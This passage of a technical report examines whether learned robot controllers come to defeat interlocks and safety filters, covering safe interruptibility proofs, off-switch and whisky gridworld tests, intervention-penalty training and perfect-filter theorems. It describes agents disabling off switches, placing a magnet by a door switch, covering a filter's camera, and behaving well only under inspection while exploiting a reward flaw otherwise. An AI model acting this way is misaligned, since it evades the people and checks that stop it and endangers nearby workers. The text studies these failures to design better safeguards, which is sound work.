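A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American company developing general-purpose humanoid robots, contains more about safeguards, but only as one side's allegations. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also alleges that the company had rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

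According to the law firm DDG's summary, the complaint alleges that a robot struck a refrigerator hard enough to leave a deep dent and narrowly missed an employee. It also alleges that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses, and that it removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without the safety team's approval. Gruendel says he recommended maintaining a certified emergency-stop system.

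A Figure spokesperson called the claims "falsehoods" and said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange whose news page drew on CNBC's reporting. If the claims are all true, the company's own staff, not the robot, removed the safety feature.

### Why a learned controller's defeat might go unrecorded

None of these records describes a learned controller defeating a safety-rated interlock in service. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, partly because most of the data are too old. Layne's figures end in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the analysis of severe injuries in 2022. Few robots with learned controllers worked near people in those years, and even the Gemini trial at Mercedes-Benz in 2026 was a proof of concept.

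More operating experience would help only if interlock defeats were recorded. Suppose 1,000 robots with learned controllers each work near people for 2,000 hours in one year, and nobody reports a defeat. If every defeat would be reported, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1.5 per million hours. If only one in 100 would be reported, that limit rises to 150 per million hours, 150 times the highest rate of dangerous failure that performance level d allows.

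One in 100 may even be too high. If the arm in the example cell leaves a magnetic part holder beside the door switch, the defeat enters an injury database only if someone walks in, the arm hits them and the injury is serious enough to report. The investigator then has to work out that the arm put the magnet there, but is likely to blame a worker because workers often use magnets to defeat switches. At the refinery that Triton attacked, engineers similarly blamed the first shutdown on a mechanical fault.

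The reporting rules leave further gaps. Federal severe-injury reports exclude states that run their own workplace safety programmes, including Michigan, where Holbrook died. They also exclude bystanders, such as the child at the show, and near misses, such as the one Gruendel alleges. After the Tempe crash, investigators could examine Uber's list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, most of which involved another vehicle hitting the test car. A robot manufacturer may keep a similar list but generally has no duty to publish it.

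Harm from people bypassing or switching off safeguards is much better documented than harm from robots learning to defeat them. People don't always bypass safeguards to save time. Uber restricted its own braking system to avoid false alarms and disabled Volvo's because the two were incompatible, and nobody knows why Holbrook climbed the wall. If a company's learned robot stops too often, switching off the scanner is also much easier than training a policy to avoid it. An integrator therefore has to protect the interlock from the company's staff as well as from the robot.

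## Theory of agents that learn while being interrupted

Accident records contain no clear case of a learned controller defeating an interlock, but theory can predict what a robot will eventually learn under a given training algorithm if it is repeatedly interrupted. The predictions differ sharply between algorithms. For one common algorithm, what the robot learns depends on whether the software logs the action the controller chose or the action the robot carried out.

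### When a detour pays for itself

Suppose a robot earns 1.0 per step when nothing interrupts it, and 0.7 per step on average when an interlock sometimes stops it. The discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.99. If the robot carries on as before, its expected return is

0.7 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 70.

Now suppose the robot can end the interruptions for good by making a detour, such as carrying a magnet to the door switch. The detour takes k steps and earns nothing, but every later step earns 1.0. The expected return is then

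0.99ᵏ × 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 0.99ᵏ × 100.

The detour is worthwhile whenever 0.99ᵏ is greater than 0.7. Since 0.99³⁵ is 0.703 and 0.99³⁶ is 0.696, the robot should take a detour of up to 35 steps. This calculation doesn't assume that the robot wants to survive. The robot would make the same detour to fetch a gripper that raised its reward from 0.7 to 1.0.

The longest worthwhile detour depends heavily on the discount factor. The limit is three steps at 0.9 and 356 at 0.999. It also depends on how much output the stops prevent. In the example cell, they reduce output from 360 parts an hour to 300. If each part counts as one step and the discount factor is 0.99, a detour is worthwhile if it takes no longer than three minutes, the time needed to place 18 parts. With the reshaped bin and the hatch for clearing jams, the cell would lose only three parts an hour, and even a detour as short as the time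 needed to place one part would lose more than it gained.

The calculation identifies the policy with the higher return, but training may never find that policy. Some algorithms also stop optimizing for the highest return once something overrides the robot's actions.

### Safe interruptibility

Interruptions can distort what a robot learns even if it cannot tamper with anything. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or carry in a box from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Fetching a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

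Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the robot actually takes that action with probability

θ I(s) π_stop(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s).

In the example cell, I(s) would be 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. The imposed behaviour, π_stop, would be to stand still. The term θ is the probability that a stop takes effect when one is called for.

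A learning agent, a controller that learns from rewards, is safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be best with no further interruptions. Such an agent does not learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, has this property. A related algorithm called Sarsa does not, but a small change makes it safely interruptible.

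The paper also proves a weaker version of this result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but the agent is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently capable agent must resist being stopped.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" for a different requirement, that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for this. Safe interruptibility removes a reason to tamper, but the robot may still be able to. The document therefore advises developers to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the example cell's separate safety controller already is.

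The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including the actions that the interlock exists to prevent, so some stops must fail during training. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the probability θ that a stop works at step t is 1 − c/log(t), where c is at most 1. If c is 1, about 7% of stops still fail after a million steps. A smaller c reduces that share, but no integrator would deliberately let a door interlock fail while people are using the door, so the condition is practical only in simulation or in an empty cell.

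If the interlock always works, the agent never observes what happens when the arm keeps moving with the door open. Its policy could therefore be indifferent to the interlock and still depend on it to stop the arm.

### A model in which the executed action can differ

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this work to many other kinds of override. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each action in each state. The model assumes that the agent always carries out the action its policy chooses.

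Their modified-action Markov decision process drops that assumption. It adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), that gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The model covers an interlock that forces the arm to stand still, a safety filter that replaces unsafe actions, and a worn motor that sometimes fails to respond. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

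Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which an algorithm can favour policies that escape such changes:

- An adversarial state incentive favours steering towards states with fewer interruptions. A robot might disable its off switch, move out of a supervisor's sight or leave a magnet beside the door switch.
- An adversarial policy incentive favours shaping the policy itself so that nothing interrupts it in the current state. A robot might choose an action that just satisfies a filter's rule, or have a network that misleadingly looks harmless to an inspector.

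An algorithm can create one incentive without the other, so a test in which a robot has nothing to disable may miss the danger.

### Why Q-learning ignores the stops

The off-switch test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the mechanism. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. Its path runs through a corridor where one tile has a 50% chance of freezing it until the run ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes eight steps and the route via the button takes 12.

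An agent that ignores the button scores 50 − 8 = 42 if it gets through and −100 if it freezes. Without discounting, its average score is −29. An agent that presses the button scores 50 − 12 = 38 every time.

Direct reward maximisation compares only such totals. Evolution strategies, for example, try many slightly different policies and shift towards the ones that score best. Since 38 is far better than −29, they favour the button, regardless of why the totals differ.

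Q-learning instead keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and then always choosing the best one available. After each step the algorithm adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α controls the size of the adjustment, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over all actions a′ in that state. In the corridor, this works as follows:

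1. The policy chooses "left", towards the goal, but the interruption makes the agent go "up" into a wall, so it stays where it is.
2. The software records that the agent went up and lost a point.
3. The algorithm adjusts the entry for "up" on that tile and leaves the entry for "left" alone.
4. In other runs the agent really does go left and reaches the goal, so the entry for "left" stays high.
5. When the algorithm evaluates the step that led to the tile, it uses the tile's highest entry, which is the one for "left".

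The tile therefore looks as valuable as if nothing ever froze the agent there. The direct route from the start appears to be worth 42 and the route through the button 38, so the Q-learning agent does not press the button. Langlois and Everitt prove that this holds for any rule for modifying actions, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

The result depends on which action the software records in step 2. Leike and colleagues had to change the software so that it learned from the action the agent carried out. If it had recorded "left", the frozen runs would have lowered the entry for "left", and the button would have become attractive to the agent.

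On a real robot, it is easier to record the wrong action than the right one. When the safety controller cuts the power, the task controller has a record of the command it sent and detects that the arm did not move. For the proof to apply, developers would have to define a "stand still" action and log it for every step of a two-minute stop. The problem gets harder if the controller also observes that the power is off, because no action has any effect in that state. Q-learning would then probably treat the stop as part of the environment and learn to avoid it. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and none of these tests examined it.

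Sarsa uses almost the same update as Q-learning, but replaces the maximum with the entry for the next action. In empirical Sarsa, the next action is the one the agent carries out, so a forced "up" lowers the value of everything that led to the corridor. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy, as if nothing had intervened, and learns the same values as Q-learning.

Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or the best policy it could follow (off-policy). But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still learns without taking interruptions into account, so the distinction does not reliably predict how interruptions affect an algorithm.

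### The off-switch and self-damage tests

Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on the off-switch grid and on a second task from Leike and colleagues, in which the agent can damage its own control. A bottle of whisky is between the agent and a gold coin worth 50 points. Drinking the whisky earns five points, but afterwards the agent's moves are random 90% of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. A sensible agent walks around the bottle. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and biased the random moves away from the gold, to make it easier for the agent to learn about the damage.

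| Algorithm | Steers towards states with fewer interruptions | Shapes its policy to avoid interruption | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Left alone | Drank it |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Left alone | Drank it |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Disabled | Avoided it |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Disabled | Avoided it |

No algorithm behaved well on both tasks, because the model treats forced stops and drunken stumbles alike, as cases where the executed action differs from the chosen one. Q-learning ignores this difference, so its value for the tile after the whisky assumes the agent can still walk straight to the gold. Empirical Sarsa includes the difference, so its estimates reflect the reward lost to the off switch as well as to the whisky.

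The designer can handle both interlock stops and mechanical wear correctly by logging them differently. If the software logs the executed action when an interlock stops the arm, Q-learning ignores the stop. If it logs the chosen action when a worn gearbox makes the arm miss its target, Q-learning treats the wear as part of the environment and learns to avoid causing it. Somebody has to tell the two apart, though, and when the arm fails to move, the task controller's data look much the same whether a worker opened the door or a motor failed.

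The off-switch result for virtual Sarsa is less solid than it looks in the table. The algorithm's probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training, and individual runs moved between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that task. Training with the shrinking rate that their proof requires would have taken far too long.

In a third test, a supervisor inspected the agent's policy before letting the agent act. The agent could do a task in reality or in a simulation, and in either it could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Whenever the agent entered the real task, the supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the agent lost three points.

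Evolution strategies learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned about 2.7 points per run, compared with 1.8 without exploiting the flaw. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, but they were nearly always stopped and averaged about −2.6 points. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two may still be preferable, because the repeated aborts make the faulty reward obvious. However, in the terms used for the example cell, both policies depended on the safeguard, though they did not defeat it, and they would exploit the flaw unhindered if someone removed the supervisor.

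### Where PPO is likely to fall

Many robots that learn by reinforcement use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than Q-learning or Sarsa. PPO trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the expected return. When the return exceeds the critic's estimate, PPO makes the preceding actions more likely, but limits how much the policy can change at once.

None of the proofs covers PPO. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. The nearest test result comes from Leike and colleagues, who also trained A2C, an older actor-critic algorithm, and found that it learned to press the button.

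We can infer what PPO would do in the off-switch grid from its update. Suppose an untrained policy takes each route half the time. Runs through the corridor average −29 and runs by way of the button score 38, so the average across all runs is 4.5. PPO would make turning towards the button more likely, because those runs score above average. This suggests that PPO has an incentive to steer towards states with fewer interruptions.

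A correction already in use would probably not remove that incentive. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained simulated drones with PPO while another controller sometimes took over the steering. They masked the actor's updates during those steps so that PPO would not credit the actor with actions the drone never carried out, but they still trained the critic on the whole flight.

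In the off-switch grid, such a mask would cover the steps on the corridor tile. The agent decides to turn towards the button earlier, when nothing is overriding it, so the mask would not change the update for that decision. The drone tests cannot settle this, because the takeovers during training came at random times and the drones could not prevent them.

The other incentive is harder to predict. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of PPO's type, on a task with three options worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment reversed the policy's ranking of the options, so the agent was least likely to get the option its policy made most probable. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst option and earned 0.55 on average. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better options and earned −0.54, slightly less than Q-learning. An algorithm of this type can evidently fail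 to find the policy that best exploits a modification. That failure can't be relied on as a safeguard, since the task looked nothing like an interlock.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give a reason to analyse the actor and critic together. In a simplified one-step system, the critic only tries to predict the reward accurately, and the actor only picks an action that the critic predicts will lead to a high reward. Together they try to influence the world, but a diagram that treats the critic as the sole agent suggests that nothing in the system does.

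Switching off learning during each stop may not help either. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the robot still collects less reward if a stop effectively ends the run. The paper proposes moving the agent into a simulation when someone stops it, where it keeps receiving observations and rewards as if nothing had happened. In the off-switch grid, a frozen run would then continue virtually to the goal and score 42, which would remove the advantage of the button. For a factory cell, the developers would need a simulator good enough to estimate what the arm would have earned during those two minutes.

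### Training that penalises every stop

Some developers deliberately train robots to avoid interruptions. A person watches the robot and presses an emergency stop when it does something unacceptable, and the algorithm deducts a point for each stop. This is convenient when nobody can write down a good reward function, but it trains the robot to have the incentive that Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove.

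*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated landing task in which the supervisor intervened if the craft descended too quickly near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether instead of landing, because hovering also avoided interventions.

How well such training works depends on how much the robot can learn about the task from the stops. If a supervisor stops the robot whenever it doesn't take the best action, only the best policy avoids every stop. But if the supervisor stops it only for one dangerous action in one situation, a huge number of policies avoid every stop, and many are useless.

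A door interlock is near the uninformative end of this range. It stops the arm when a worker opens the door, whatever the arm is doing, so a stop is almost no evidence of whether the arm was working well. If the only reward were a penalty for each stop, a policy that defeated the switch by putting a magnet beside it would get a perfect score.

Pronovost and colleagues address this by also penalising departures from an earlier policy, such as one trained on demonstrations. With this penalty, their craft landed successfully. The same penalty might discourage the magnet trick if nobody in the demonstrations had parked a holder beside the switch, but it would not rule the trick out. Developers who use this kind of training could also count only the stops a person triggers because of the robot's behaviour, and leave door openings out of the score.

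### What the proofs leave out

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that store a separate table entry for every action in every state. A robot with a camera encounters too many states for that, so it uses a neural network instead. Adjusting the network's estimate for one action usually changes its estimates for others, so a bad experience while standing still could also make "keep moving" look worse. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, did ignore the off switch. But they used small networks on a tiny grid, trained each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

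They had also turned off one of Rainbow's standard features, which updates the agent's estimates from the rewards of several consecutive steps, including steps in which something overrides the agent. With three-step updates, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. By the reasoning behind the earlier results, such updates would probably also end its indifference to an off switch. A developer who chooses "a form of Q-learning" for that indifference could therefore lose it through an ordinary performance setting.

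The guarantees also describe the policy that learning reaches after unlimited training. A policy that a company installs after a few weeks may still be far from that point. In the third of Langlois and Everitt's tests, for example, the algorithms that later exploited the flaw did the real task properly at first. A developer who stopped training early could have mistaken that behaviour for the final result.

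The original models also assume that the agent observes the complete state of the world. Conrad and colleagues extended the modified-action model to agents that see only part of it and must rely on memory. In their simulations, taking over the steering disturbed a drone's memory, and the drone sometimes crashed after regaining control. They simulated each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with a takeover and once without, and excluded pairs with a crash during the takeover or in the next 1.5 seconds. In about 15% of the remaining pairs, a drone with a standard memory network crashed after the takeover but not in the uninterrupted flight. The figure was 4% to 6% for networks that received a signal about the takeover. Wiping the memory after a takeover gave worse results.

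A similar problem could arise when a worker resets the example cell, because the arm's memory may still contain the old positions of parts that the worker has just moved. A policy that perfectly ignores interruptions can therefore be dangerous in the first seconds after one. Such a policy also cannot prepare for a planned stop, for instance by putting down a heavy part before the shift ends. Orseau and Armstrong noted that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

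Kenton and colleagues argue that the diagrams Langlois and Everitt use to identify incentives are reliable only if the rules governing the rest of the system do not depend on the agent's policy. A company breaks this condition if it shrinks the scanner's protective field because the arm stops too often. The policy then influences the interlock's settings through the people who maintain it, and the diagram omits this path. The proofs about Q-learning do not rely on the diagrams, but they take the rule for interrupting the agent as given and do not cover a company that keeps changing it.

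Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Most trained policies do not meet this definition once learning stops, although the training process does. This is somewhat reassuring, because although a frozen policy may keep placing a magnet beside the door switch, it will not learn a new way to defeat the interlock after the integrator fits a coded switch.

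That reassurance does not apply to a general-purpose model that plans as it works. Unlike the agents in these proofs, such a model may already have learned what an off switch does, and it can change its plan within a single task without updating its network. The choice between Q-learning and PPO may therefore matter less than what the model infers from its instructions, which only tests of the models themselves can reveal.

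## Proofs about filters that override unsafe actions

A robot loses output when an interlock stops it, and can regain that output by defeating the interlock. A safety filter reduces output less because it corrects individual actions and lets the robot keep working. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes such a filter as a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. In October 2025, researchers proved that a policy trained with a perfect filter can do its task as well as any safe policy. But the proof assumes that nothing the robot does can change the filter.

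### The safe set of a braking robot

Suppose a mobile robot drives straight towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most a metres per second every second. From speed v, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. It can avoid the wall only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ v² / (2a).

If a is 2, the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. At 1 metre per second and 0.20 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 0.45 metres per second.

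The safe set consists of the states from which the machine can always avoid failure. Here, failure means touching the wall, and the safe set contains every combination of distance and speed that satisfies the inequality. A robot inside the set can always stay inside it, by braking if necessary.

A filter therefore has to check where an action leads as well as where the robot is now. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, 0.40 metres from the wall:

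- If the policy proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second squared, the robot will be 0.29 metres from the wall after a tenth of a second, at a speed that requires 0.36 metres to stop. The filter has to block this.
- If the policy proposes to hold its speed, the robot will have 0.30 metres left and need 0.25. The filter can allow this.

At the next check, holding the same speed would leave only 0.20 metres, so the filter has to intervene.

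### Switching to a backup controller

A filter can intervene by handing control to a simple backup controller, which in this case brakes as hard as it can. Before each step, the filter simulates the robot carrying out the policy's action and then switching to the backup. If the simulated robot stops without touching anything, the policy keeps control for that step. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The backup therefore takes over only at the last moment when braking still works.

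*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares this method, called model predictive shielding, with a more flexible one called gatekeeper. Suppose a robot has to cross a three-metre aisle where it must never stop because forklifts drive through. Model predictive shielding checks only what happens if the backup takes over after the next step. At the edge of the aisle, braking one step later would leave the robot standing in the aisle, so the filter always stops it at the edge. Gatekeeper also checks what happens if the backup takes over later. If it finds that the robot can drive for four seconds and then brake safely on the far side, it lets the robot cross.

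Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. But both methods test safety by checking whether the backup manoeuvre would work. If the backup can only brake, the filter may stop a robot that could have steered safely around an obstacle.

### Changing the action as little as possible

The other main design replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. In the example above, the robot has 0.30 metres left at 1 metre per second, and the backup would brake at the full 2 metres per second squared. A filter of this kind would brake at 0.95, which is just enough to keep the robot in the safe set for the next step.

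Many such filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. In words, the robot may use up its safety margin only in proportion to how much is left. It can approach the edge quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge the margin may not shrink at all. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the policy's proposal.

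Safety depends heavily on the choice of h. If h is the distance to the wall, the rule becomes v ≤ αd. With α at 3 per second, the robot may travel at 3 metres per second when it is one metre away, although it would need 2.25 metres to stop. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule like this, which ignored the limit on acceleration, on a simulated point moving along a line. The rule kept 99.95% of runs safe with α at 0.5, but none with α at 3. If h is instead the distance that would be left after braking, d − v²/(2a), the rule requires full braking at the edge of the safe set, which the robot can always deliver.

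### The perfect-filter theorem

A filter that keeps changing a robot's actions might seem bound to make the robot worse at its job. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not happen. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which meets two conditions in every state of the largest possible safe set:

- Whatever the policy proposes, the action that the robot carries out keeps it in the set.
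- If the proposed action would already keep the robot in the set, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The second condition is strict enough to rule out a barrier function that slows the robot early, or a backup filter that brakes when the robot could have steered around the obstacle.

With a perfect filter, the theorem guarantees that the robot never leaves the safe set during training, even if the policy is untrained and acts at random. It also guarantees that a learning algorithm that would normally converge still does so with the filter in place, and that the best policy under the filter earns the same return as the best policy that never does anything unsafe. Therefore, if training stops at a policy within ε of the best filtered return, that policy is also within ε of the best safe return.

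The robot starts in the safe set, and the filter keeps it there at each step, so it is guaranteed never to leave.

In their convergence argument, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. When the policy proposes 1 metre per second and the filter reduces it to 0.25, the effect is the same as if the motor could not go any faster. The surroundings still follow fixed rules and the rewards are still bounded, so existing convergence proofs apply, provided their other conditions hold, such as enough exploration.

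The proof about the return compares two equations. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the robot carries out when the policy proposes a in state s. The best return under the filter, V(s), satisfies

V(s) = max [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)],

where the maximum is over all proposals a, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. For a policy restricted to safe actions, the equation is the same except that there is no filter and the maximum is over safe actions only.

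Suppose the robot can choose between 0.1, 0.25 and 1.0 metres per second, and only the first two speeds are safe. The filter leaves those two unchanged and replaces 1.0 with 0.25, so the robot always moves at 0.1 or 0.25. A safe policy without the filter can choose between the same two speeds, so the best option is the same in both cases. This holds in every state because a perfect filter can produce every safe action and no others, so the two equations are identical.

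The equation also has only one solution. If the largest difference between two solutions in any state were D, applying the equation to both would reduce it to at most γD. But applying the equation doesn't change a solution, so D is at most γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be zero. The best filtered return and the best safe return are therefore equal.

### Finding a perfect filter

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, but for most robots nobody can compute one. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. A six-joint arm has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint. With 50 values per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has about 16 billion cells, and a twelve-dimensional one has about 2 × 10²⁰.

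Developers therefore approximate the safe set, often with a neural network. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues point out in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) that the guarantee disappears if the approximate set contains any state from which the robot can't stay in the set. Developers can instead use a smaller set that is obviously safe, such as the states in which the robot is standing still, but the robot then performs worse. In 400 simulated reaching tasks per method, a planner that had to end every plan at a standstill never failed, but with short planning horizons it followed its target much less closely than the other planners. A planner without any condition on how its plans ended failed almost 70% of the tasks when it looked only 75 milliseconds ahead.

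An approximate filter that is too strict keeps the robot safe but may lower its return, while one that is too permissive can let it crash. Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. The first used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. The second simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback manoeuvre and checked that the car would come to a stop. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the policies performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones. But the filter could predict the simulated car's motion far more accurately than it could predict a real robot's on a factory floor.

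A weaker result holds when the developers have to learn the rules of the robot's surroundings from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a filter built on a learned model can be near-optimal, with a bound on the loss in cumulative reward.

A perfect filter also needs accurate information about the state of the world. Zhang and colleagues ran their filter on a humanoid that received laser scans 10 times a second, while its controller acted 50 times a second. A scan could therefore be a tenth of a second old, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in that time. They did not measure the effect of such delays in the hardware demonstrations.

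Developers must also define failure correctly. If they define it in the example cell as only the gripper touching a person, a filter can meet every condition of the theorem and still let the steel bar in the gripper hit a worker.

### Fixed rules and safe starts

The theorem also requires the filter and the robot's surroundings to follow the same rules throughout, and brake wear can violate this requirement. If the mobile robot's braking falls from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.33 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. A filter that still allows only 0.25 metres would let it hit the wall at half a metre per second. An integrator can guard against this by designing the filter for the weakest braking that the maintenance schedule allows, but the filter will then intervene earlier.

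Training must also start in a safe state, because a perfect filter has no defined behaviour outside the safe set. In Zhang and colleagues' test with the moving point, no action could keep the point safe from 350 of 4,096 random starts. In such cases their filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm, which in this test was to brake at once. They also simulated pushing a humanoid near an area reserved for people. The filtered robot stayed out of the area in 85% of runs, sometimes by falling away from it, compared with 22% for an unfiltered one. These results don't guarantee safety, but the filter's behaviour outside the safe set matters in a real cell because a person can appear unexpectedly.

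The theory does not easily account for people who appear unexpectedly. A safe action has to keep the robot in the safe set for every possible outcome, however unlikely. If a worker could step out from behind a shelf right next to the arm at any moment, the arm would never be allowed to move. Even standing still would not qualify as safe if a worker walking into a motionless arm counted as a failure.

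Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Turning Safety into Competence*, for two robots that play against each other. A robot in the safe set must be able to stay there whatever its opponent does, and if the robots collide, the one that was approaching faster is counted as at fault. They prove that with perfect filters, neither robot can gain by switching to a different safe policy. The result assumes that both players act safely, but a factory worker hurrying to clear a jam may not.

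### When the robot can reach the filter

If the robot cannot alter the filter, it cannot get more reward by proposing unsafe actions than by following the best safe policy. Suppose a filter in the example cell slows the arm near people. The best safe policy places 300 parts an hour, while an unfiltered arm would place 360. The filter turns every dangerous speed a policy proposes into a safe action, so no policy that training finds can place more than 300 parts an hour.

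This guarantee assumes that the filter is a fixed function of the true state of the world, but a real filter depends on sensors and software. If the arm can put a part holder in front of the filter's camera, the filter may calculate that a person is two metres away when the person is half a metre away. The theorem then no longer applies, and the incentive to steer away from interruptions returns. If the arm covers the camera once and loses 12 parts of production doing so, it makes 2,868 parts in an eight-hour shift instead of 2,400.

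Oh and colleagues' training setup would do nothing to discourage this. It treats the filter as part of the environment, so the algorithm learns from the action the policy proposed, not the one the robot carried out. Langlois and Everitt's analysis implies that Q-learning is no longer indifferent to an off switch when it learns from such records. This is harmless as long as the robot has no way to disable the filter, but it matters if the robot can do so by covering a camera. Recording the executed action instead would not fully solve the problem, because the proof for Q-learning requires data on every action, including those the filter always blocks.

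Developers could also define a covered camera as a failure. The filter would then block any movement that brought a part holder close to the lens, and the theorem would again apply to this kind of tampering. But developers would have to anticipate the camera, the door switch, the scanner's bracket and every other route to tampering. Moving the camera out of the arm's reach protects it without a model of what the arm might do.

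### Proposals that the learner cannot tell apart

A policy may remain dangerous even if nobody can alter the filter that overrides its unsafe actions. Suppose the filter limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second while a technician is inside the fence. The arm moves at 0.25 whether the policy proposes 0.3 or 3.0. Both proposals place the same number of parts and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that 3.0 is much worse.

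Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The table shows the differences between proposals that aliasing hides, assuming the arm can slow down at 2 metres per second squared. The last column gives a penalty that developers can use to tell the proposals apart.

| Proposed speed (m/s) | Speed with the filter (m/s) | Stopping distance without the filter | Squared correction |
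|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 cm | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 2 cm | 0.0025 |
| 3.0 | 0.25 | 225 cm | 7.56 |

Training can push the proposals further above the limit. Suppose the policy's proposals average 0.3 metres per second and vary randomly by about 0.1 in either direction. Roughly three in ten then fall below the limit of 0.25, and the arm moves more slowly as a result. If faster movement earns more reward, the algorithm will raise the average until almost no proposals fall below the limit. Beyond that point, nothing in the reward lowers the average again.

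The perfect-filter theorem does not rule out this outcome. A policy that always proposes 0.25 metres per second and one that always proposes 3.0 perform equally well under the filter, so the theorem counts both as optimal. Its guarantee covers the policy and the filter together, so it does not apply if the company copies the policy to a cell without the filter. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly trained policies depend on their filters in practice.

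Training without the filter and adding it later would avoid aliasing, but it can reduce both performance and safety. When Zhang and colleagues did not train the policy through the filter, its average score on a driving task fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%, because the policy had never learned to work with the corrections. A developer who wants good performance therefore has a reason to keep the filter on throughout training, but that is also when dependence on the filter can develop.

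### Remedies for action aliasing

Markgraf and colleagues compare three ways to make the learner distinguish between 0.3 and 3.0.

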